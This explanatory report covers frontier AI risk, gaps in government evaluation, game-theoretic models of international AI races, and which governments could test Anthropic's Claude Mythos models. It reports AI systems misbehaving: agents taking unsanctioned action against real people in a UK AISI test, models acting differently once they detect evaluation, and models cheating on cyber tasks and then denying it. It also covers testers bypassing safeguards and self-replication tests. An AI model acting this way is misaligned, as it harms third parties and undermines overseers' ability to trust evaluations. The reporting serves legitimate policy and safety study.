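# Frontier AI risks that no single government fully understands, and the international coordination they call for

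## What it means to say that no government understands frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The same model may write software, explain a chemical reaction and operate a web browser, whereas older systems each did one job. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and added that AI's full potential is still unclear. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer a frontier model, even though its capabilities have not declined, because newer models have surpassed it.

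A few companies build nearly all frontier AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi are among the main Chinese developers. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter them. Most states host no frontier developer. Their officials learn about frontier AI from the companies, from other governments, or from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work.

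Two government bodies that run evaluations matter most here. The British government founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The risks in question

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, above all in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological weapons. In December 2025 UK AISI summed up its first two years of testing. Models then completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9 per cent in 2023, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT). The models also outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and helped non-experts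 succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. Safeguards improved too. UK AISI's testers had once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules and now needed several hours, though they could still get past every system's protections in some way.

The institute estimated at the time that the length of the cyber tasks a model could finish unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

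Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can cause harm that nobody intended. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote in a 2025 letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks". UK AISI tests for some of the skills involved, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Success rates on those tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also reports the institute's caveats that the models would probably fail under real conditions and that the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

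The AI Security Institute has since had a mild case of this in its own laboratory. In July 2026 its staff ran several models on the same cyber challenge, for a total of 122 runs, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The permissive settings make these runs a poor guide to how often agents act this way in ordinary use, but the incident shows that a specialist government team can set a test and not foresee what the agents will do in it.

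The remaining kind of risk concerns failures that spread through shared systems. Banks, ministries and phone makers worldwide rely on the same few encryption standards, so a weakness in one standard affects all who use it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic saw no immediate threat in the work. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately warned of a significant one. A security researcher consulted by IT Pro for *Confused by warnings?* thought the agencies were answering different questions, since an adversary can collect encrypted traffic now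 and decrypt it years later. Even so, officials of one government who had the companies' findings gave the public two different accounts of the danger.

### Four things a government may lack

"No government understands these risks" can mean that governments lack access to the models, staff able to test them, information about what companies in other countries are doing, or scientific knowledge that nobody has yet. These gaps have different remedies, and sharing between governments would help with only some of them.

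UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on the goodwill of developers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and they can withdraw it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. OpenAI did let the institute test a version of its GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing the model in November, so its refusal was not permanent, but the company decided when to give access.

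Outside assessors also differ in how much access they get. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four private assessors, who may receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged the terms well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The terms still allow assessors to learn far more than they could by putting questions to a finished model. The difference matters because risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing the model, as the AI Security Institute observed in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

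Sharing can solve a lack of access. As far as trade secrets and official secrecy allow, the developer can give more evaluators access to the model, or a government that has tested it can share its results.

A government with access still needs people who can use it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025, Kyle claimed that Britain had the world's largest government team working on AI capabilities and risks. CAISI, its American counterpart, receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The United States therefore spends much less on testing frontier developers' products than Britain does, although it has the most frontier developers and Britain has only one large laboratory.

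Companies pay better than governments do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting strong technical staff anyway. Few countries could do the same, but they can use some of the institute's work. UK AISI has published parts of its testing software, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Secrecy limits how much can be shared. When the British government set up the institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the evaluators need very sensitive knowledge. A state will share a method for testing cyber skills more readily than a list of which steps in making a nerve agent it most fears a model could supply.

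Governments find it harder to see what happens inside other countries' companies. The NSA said, for example, that frontier companies had told the US government about encryption findings that affect systems now in use. A government without such a channel depends on the companies, or on Washington, to tell it. The United States and China have even less information about each other's companies. Speaking in Munich a few weeks after DeepSeek's models had startled Western observers, Kyle cited the company as proof of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be.

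Companies face the same problem with one another. OpenAI said it recently paused training without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Sharing information would close this gap in principle, since someone knows what goes on inside each company. But the party being observed decides what to share, and a rival's report about its own laboratories is of little use to a government that cannot check it.

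### What the developers do not know either

The remaining gap is that some questions about frontier models have no known answer, and the people who built the models are no better able to answer them than anyone else.

The plainest official statement of this is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), the British institute's director and director of research. The letter is dated 29 November 2026, and the prime minister's office published it the next day at Burnham's request (AI Security Institute, 2026). The two directors believe that if development continues as it is now, human oversight and control could fall behind the models' capabilities, but they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reproduces that passage and another saying that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once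 the acceleration has begun. De Zoete and Burnikell were firmer about safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence exists that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell found only that nobody can yet show the techniques will work. That is a weaker claim than saying they will fail, and much harder to dispute.

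The fullest account of the directors' evidence is in the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia. They drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from under 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. They also see danger well before that point. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will hand the checking to other models, and a missed error may affect the next generation.

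De Zoete and Burnikell also explain what could prove them wrong. Progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or fresh training data, or because the models are weak at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures come from the developers' internal estimates, which they had to take on trust, so the letter is best read as the considered opinion of a well-placed team.

Reliable evidence is scarce after three years of testing, partly because evaluations have become less trustworthy as models improve. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes a 3 December post in which OpenAI conceded that "measuring alignment is difficult". Alignment means that a model behaves as its developer intends, and OpenAI wants to know whether this holds in far more situations than it can test. A stronger model also detects signs that it is being tested, such as made-up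 data or inconsistent replies from a software tool, and may then behave differently.

To measure the effect, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, ran six models through a safety test of whether a model respects warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. When its reasoning identified the purpose correctly, the model respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. When it settled on the opposite purpose, resisting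 malicious instructions planted in the material, the rate was 22.8 per cent.

The result is reassuring about these six models, since one might have feared the opposite, that models behave well only when tested. It is less reassuring about testing, because an evaluator who had only the test scores would have badly misjudged the models. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

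Cheating also makes scores less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found it in all five, and that most of the models did not admit to it when asked. If a model reaches the answer by a forbidden method, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it, and the measured capability depends on that choice.

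Some tests are also too easy. METR, an American non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. The following month, it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

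UK AISI had the same problem in the autumn. According to the Turkish news site Mynet, in *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, the institute's experts spent five months building a cyber test that they hoped to use for several months more, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours. The tested version lacked the public version's cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do, not what an ordinary user could get from it. This left UK AISI without a test hard enough to find the model's limit.

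Developers also lack a common measure of capability. OpenAI has proposed basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has reservations about this measure because laboratories can hardly compare their values and it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because those values come from the company's internal code.

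Governments cannot learn from each other what none of them knows, but they can share the work of finding it out. Researchers have a fair idea of where to begin, though nobody can say how long the work will take. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists better measurement of AI risk and methods for assessing loss of control among its priorities.

### Understanding alone and managing alone

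Governments have been more willing to admit that they cannot manage these risks alone than that they cannot understand them alone. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that many AI risks are international and best addressed through cooperation. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson similarly said that the risks do not stop at borders and that "no country can tackle them alone", as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Neither statement addresses whether a government can understand the risks alone.

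Understanding a risk is different from being able to control it. A government might fully understand a flaw in a shared encryption standard and still be unable to make foreign banks replace it. It might also ban a class of models at home while understanding very little about them. So the plentiful evidence that risks cross borders does not establish that a state needs other states' help to understand them.

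Some official language comes closer to the stronger claim without making it. In June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on collaborating so that the risks of advanced AI are "rigorously understood and managed", in the AI Security Institute's summary. That commits them to working together, but it doesn't rule out either being able to do the work alone. When Burnham warned of AI improving itself in ways that "we can't fully understand", he meant people in general, and was not describing a limit on what Britain could find out without help.

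### Could the United States learn enough alone?

The claim that no state can understand these risks alone is hardest to defend for the United States, which has most of the leading developers and most of the world's AI computing capacity. Congress could require every developer to open its models, training records and incident logs to federal evaluators. This is technically possible, since OpenAI already gives private assessors some access of this kind, and companies already bring sensitive discoveries to the US government. Staff would cost little by the standards of the federal budget. Matching UK AISI would take about 80 million dollars a year, eight times CAISI's present allocation. On this view, the US government could understand these risks but has chosen not to. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but a successor could decide otherwise.

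The objection is right about access and staff. Safety claims in the United States still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, as the Federation of American Scientists complained in September in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). But American lawmakers could change that without asking another country.

The usual reply makes two arguments of unequal strength. One is that the necessary science does not yet exist. OpenAI has complete access to its own models and a large expert staff, but no dependable way to measure the models' alignment, so a federal agency with the same access would meet the same obstacle. This shows that the United States does not understand the risks now and could not do so merely by passing a law, but not that it needs partners. The United States has nearly all the relevant models and many of the world's researchers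 within its borders, so it could presumably do much of the missing science itself, though more slowly than with help.

The other part concerns China, where the United States is in the same position as other governments. Its laws do not oblige a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing to report anything. American evaluators can download and test an open-weight Chinese model after its release, and intelligence agencies may learn more, though how much is not public. Neither testing nor intelligence is a substitute for knowing what a company does with models it has not released. De Zoete and Burnikell stressed that developers in general increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them.

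How much this blind spot matters depends on how far Chinese developers are behind. If a dangerous capability appears only in the most advanced models, and American companies build those models, American evaluators have a chance to find it at home first. They would still not know when a Chinese laboratory reached it, or whether the safeguards there were working. If the gap closes, or if accidents depend more on a company's carelessness than on its model's capability, the United States could miss the first warning. The Chinese government has the same problem with American companies, which build more of the frontier models.

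## Why incomplete knowledge makes coordination between states harder

A government must decide how much caution to require of its own AI companies without being able to observe what its rivals' laboratories are doing. This creates a coordination problem in which each state would gain from joint action, but none has sufficient reason to act without assurance about the others. Part of the difficulty would remain even if every government understood frontier AI perfectly, because a state bears the burden of its own caution while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Incomplete knowledge makes the problem worse because governments that disagree about the danger also disagree about how much caution is justified.

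### Harm abroad and costs at home

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. In a hypothetical example, five countries of equal size each have one AI developer, and a safety rule costs each country 10 to apply. Without the rule, each developer causes expected harm of 30, spread evenly so that each country suffers 6 of it. A country that adopts the rule alone pays 10 to save itself 6. If all five adopt it, each pays 10 and avoids 30 (6 from its own developer and 24 from the others), which leaves it 20 better off. But whatever the others do, each country is 4 worse off for applying the rule itself, so each invests too little in safety.

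Frontier AI fits this pattern best where harm spreads through shared systems such as encryption standards. Strict rules at home also protect a country less than its citizens might expect. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to systems from countries with laxer ones.

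The five-country example assumes that everyone knows the harm is 30, but no government has a reliable figure. An official who would rather not impose the rule can claim that the harm is only 5, too low to justify even a common rule, and nobody can prove the official wrong.

### Who pays for the tests

A public good is something that nobody can be stopped from using, and one party's use doesn't leave less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. A published test result is also a public good. If UK AISI spends months establishing that a model can plan a cyberattack and then publishes the result, the Brazilian government can act on it without paying for the work, and Britain loses nothing. Each state would therefore prefer that another state paid, and if they all wait,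 nobody runs the test. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and research institutions to hold back in the same way.

Before publication, though, a government can share a result with chosen allies and keep it from everyone else. Economists call a result shared this way a club good. A club can reward contributors by showing results only to states that pay or do some of the testing. Outsiders then have to judge a model's danger without the best evidence, which matters a great deal if one of them is a rival with its own frontier developers.

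The economist Mancur Olson described a well-known exception to free-riding, in which one member of a group gains so much from a public good that it will pay for it regardless of what others do. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might do this for AI safety, though they warn that powers acting separately could also encourage a race. So far Britain has come closer to doing this than the United States, which spends far less on testing. The lower American spending is consistent with free-riding, but also with a government that thinks the risks are small.

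### Restraint when a rival may race

Testing costs a state money, and holding back its developers may also lose it a lead over a rival. Whether holding them back is worthwhile depends on what the rival does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The five-country example is a version with more players. Trust does not solve the dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

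In the assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag after the other has gone off for a hare gets nothing. Each prefers the stag if the other will stay, so hunting the stag together is stable, but so is hunting hares separately. Cooperation can fail because the hunters lack confidence in each other.

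The game-theoretic model that fits frontier AI depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this with two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

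Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose that first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 4, and x is 0.3, so the gain is 1.2. Two governments could look at the same technology and estimate the shared cost (c) differently. One that puts it at 1 should race even against a restrained rival, while one that puts it at 2 should match the rival's restraint.

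Some writers think the danger is great enough to make the AI race an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues this about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, because such a race threatens the survival of its own participants. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to the popular argument that "they" will build it if "we" do not, and has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A low enough estimate makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again, and the wider debate also depends on how great people think the risk is.

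### A worked example

The following payoffs to one state are illustrative and measure nothing real. The rival's payoffs have the same form.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 if the risk is low, 3 if it is high | 2 |

Let q be the probability the state assigns to the risk being high, and p the probability it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint yields 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4p. Racing yields an average of 5 − 2q against a restrained rival and 2 against a racing one, so its expected value is p(5 − 2q) + 2(1 − p). The state should choose restraint only if 4p is larger, which requires p to exceed 2/(1 + 2q).

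A state that is certain the risk is high (q = 1) needs to put a probability of at least 0.67 on its rival's restraint before restraint is worthwhile for itself. The required probability rises to 0.77 at q = 0.8 and to 1 at q = 0.5. Below q = 0.5, the state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will show restraint, because racing alone is worth more than the 4 from joint restraint. The same table is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for a state with q below 0.5 and an assurance game for a state with q above it.

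When a state at q = 0.9 faces one at q = 0.3, the less worried state expects 4.4 from racing alone and will race whatever the other does. If the more worried state knows this, it must choose between 0 for restraint and 2 for racing, so it races too. Both end with 2, though joint restraint would have given them 4 each.

Two worried states can also end up racing. Suppose both are at 0.9, so each will hold back only if p, the chance that the other holds back, is at least 0.71. Each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other is as worried as it is, and an unworried rival would certainly race, so neither can put p above 0.6. Both therefore race, although they would have had good reason to trust each other if each had known how worried the other was.

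Arguably, high risk should make a two-sided race worse as well. If the payoff from mutual racing were only 1 when the risk is high, a state certain of high risk would need a p of just 0.5 to cooperate. No amount of trust would be enough if q were below 0.5, which is still the threshold. Greater fear of a joint race would therefore make cooperation easier for worried states but would not persuade a sceptical one.

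Shared evidence changes q, how likely a state thinks the danger is, and verification changes p, how likely it thinks its rival is to comply. Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that a state or company is keeping an agreement. A state at q = 0.3 will keep racing even with perfect verification, and a state with overwhelming evidence of danger will keep racing if it thinks its rival will cheat. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that the United States and China would need common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows what the other believes, as well as ways to check each other's conduct. Evidence can also lower q, so a government that calls for joint tests has to accept that they might reassure its rival.

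The example treats the states as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state lead and let the harm from losing control exceed anything a state could win. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence takes. Under the model's formulas, a joint pause is then stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even while the other raced. These thresholds follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody can yet say where real governments stand in relation to them. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing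 superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation that arises only between unequal states, in which a leader with a good chance of winning anyway may prefer to pause, while the state behind it sees its only opportunity and races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Unsafe choices earned more in every round of that game, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, but the risk of losing everything accumulated. Over a whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points, while two unsafe players could expect 68 points reduced in proportion to their chance of losing everything. Once that chance passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better with safety. A government that weighs one model release at a time could miss this accumulated risk,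 as could a player who looks only at the current round. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Some kinds of ignorance may make coordination easier. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the threshold for a stable pause between equals falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, because neither side can count on winning by sprinting. They expect uncertainty about who is ahead to have a similar effect. So a government that wants restraint has reason to share evidence of danger and less reason to publish how close its companies are to the next breakthrough.

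### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Most large developers have published policies built on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or government should take extra precautions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies focus on prevention and leave out what companies, governments and operators of essential services would do together if prevention failed. The omission has the same cause as the shortage of testing. Everyone benefits from a system that can absorb a shock, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff and equipment in reserve.

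Uncertainty about the thresholds makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha draws on climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. If players know where the threshold is, they can work out the total needed and divide it among themselves, and anyone who holds back can expect to bring on the disaster. Contributions collapse when the threshold is unknown, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A single contribution then shifts the odds only a little, so each player is tempted to save the money and expects others to do the same.

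No government knows the level of capability at which a model becomes uncontrollable, or whether there is a single such level. If the laboratory experiments apply to states, agreeing that the danger is real will not be enough for them to coordinate, because they will still disagree about how near it is. There is considerable doubt that the experiments do apply, because the players contribute small sums anonymously, whereas a few governments with large intelligence services watch each other for years.

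Mengesha does not expect states to agree on where the thresholds lie and proposes that they exchange plans instead. Companies, infrastructure operators and public authorities would tell one another what they would do if given events occurred, for instance through a registry kept by a public authority. Governments that disagree about how likely an accident is can still tell each other how they would respond to one. In the worked example, the plans would raise p without requiring agreement on q, but only if others believed them. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

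Conditional plans can also spread carelessness. Anthropic has reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha recognises that this is the kind of open, conditional commitment the proposal calls for, but that it lets Anthropic relax its precautions when a rival does.

### Whether failure is inevitable

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. This working paper, which Dasdan wrote with the help of AI models, lists five conditions that together lock players into a bad outcome:

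- Several independent players make decisions.
- Each player's defection harms the others.
- Defection pays more whatever the others do.
- All would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.
- Structural obstacles prevent enforcement.

Dasdan finds all five in AI development. Laboratories, states, universities and open-source communities decide separately. When one of them accelerates, the others feel pressure to follow, and everyone's risk rises. A developer that accelerates gains a lead if its rivals hold back and avoids falling behind if they do not. If all of them held back, their relative positions would stay the same and they would have time for safety work. No world authority can enforce an agreement, and developers can copy software and train models in secret. Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight counts, including the number of possible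 entrants and how easily civilian use can be separated from military use, and rates AI as the hardest case on all eight.

The list is useful because removing any one condition would break the trap. But Dasdan's defence of the fourth condition undermines the third. A state that expects to win might prefer a race to joint restraint. Dasdan replies that a hasty winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has a negative expected value. A state that believed this would have no reason to race against rivals who had stopped. Defection would no longer be the best choice in every case, and the game would be an assurance game.

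Dasdan's own example of bank runs shows the difference. A depositor gains by withdrawing money if others may withdraw theirs, but has nothing to fear if everyone stays calm. Deposit insurance removed that fear, so ordinary depositors stopped running without having to trust one another.

The argument depends on decision-makers taking catastrophic risk into account, which Dasdan concedes is one of its weaker points. If they ignore the risk, Dasdan expects the race to continue and to waste money on duplicated research and data centres, a real loss but a much smaller one than a catastrophe.

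The fifth condition is also less absolute than it sounds, since states deal with each other repeatedly. In a multi-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently should the other accelerate even once. The threat works only if each country can detect a breach, and it works better the further off AGI seems, because a government that expects AGI next year has little to fear from later punishment.

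### More players, and knowledge that spreads the danger

Restraint requires more trust when more than two states are involved. Suppose one state racing is enough to make the others abandon restraint, and a state gives each of five rivals an independent 0.9 probability of holding back. The probability that all five hold back is then only 0.59, which is below the threshold in the worked example even for a state certain that the risk is high. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to narrow the conditions under which a pause makes sense. In practice, few states host a frontier developer, so a limit on development would need far fewer participants than a climate treaty does. Open-weight models could change this by letting more countries build on the leaders' work.

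Both companies and states make these decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which races developed between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A single q for "the United States" leaves out much of this. A chief executive may think the risk is high but continue because a competitor in the same city is continuing, while officials in Washington are thinking mainly about China. Although no one can settle the international contest by law, a government can settle the domestic one. But it has to want to, and Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents also have to think about elections every four years.

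States may face different strategic games on different issues at the same time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A government that refuses any limit on its most capable models could therefore still have good reason to adopt a common testing method if others do too.

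The worked example also assumes that states can share evidence safely. A report that a model has found a new route to a pathogen may persuade a sceptical government that the risk is high, but that government, and anyone who steals the report, also learns that the route exists. Blomquist and colleagues see a similar tension in safety research, some of which also advances capabilities. Mengesha suggests giving different recipients different levels of access, or delaying release. A government can also report a result and leave out the method, but a rival that cannot repeat the test has little reason to believe the result.

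## Which governments could test Claude Mythos and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own which companies and governments could use its most capable model. By September it was coordinating those decisions with the US government. Britain's testers, who had published results on the first version within a week of its announcement, could not get access to the newest one.

The models belong to a family called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considers too useful to attackers for general sale. Since June, Anthropic has also sold Claude Fable, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

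| Model | Announced in 2026 | Who could use it at first | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected companies | Published tests within six days |
| Mythos 5 (public version: Fable 5) | 9 June | Selected companies | Had tested it by early September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Selected US organisations | None at launch |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting | Tested it before release |

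### April: Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations responsible for widely used software search their own code for flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

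Anthropic privately warned top US officials early on about the model's potential for large-scale cyberattacks, according to an Axios report relayed by Fortune (2026). Relations between the company and the government were poor at the time. About a month before the launch, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. By early May the NSA was using Mythos anyway, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was also preparing guidance to let other agencies bypass the designation. In the same week, the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were renegotiated and remained in effect, according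 to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The European Union was further from being able to test Mythos. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) wrote on 24 April about oversight the European Commission's AI Office could seek under the EU's AI Act, not access it already had. The office had been looking for a lead scientific adviser since late 2024, and the post was still vacant. Governments with neither a testing agreement nor a legal claim on Anthropic had to rely on what the company published and, from 13 April, what Britain published.

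### What the British tests settled

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

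The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks in many steps. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the section of ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

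In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Claude Mythos was probably less dangerous than Anthropic claimed, and referred readers to Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity who had argued the same. Neither Marcus nor a friend of his in the security business had been able to use the model, and the friend complained that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions it found flaws or how much people had helped. Marcus concluded that outsiders cannot tell a real warning from marketing, and that governments should therefore oversee such releases, with an international agency and a treaty to deal with China.

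Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took the danger more seriously in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball was not surprised by it, though, and judged Mythos to be about on trend for a model of its size and computing power. As evidence that the danger was real, Ball cited the companies that had joined Glasswing and an urgent meeting about Mythos that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had called with bank leaders. The companies' conduct is the better evidence, because they had the model and could see what it did to their own code, while the officials may have just taken Anthropic's word.

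These views can be reconciled, because a dangerous ability can appear when expected and a company can still exaggerate the danger.

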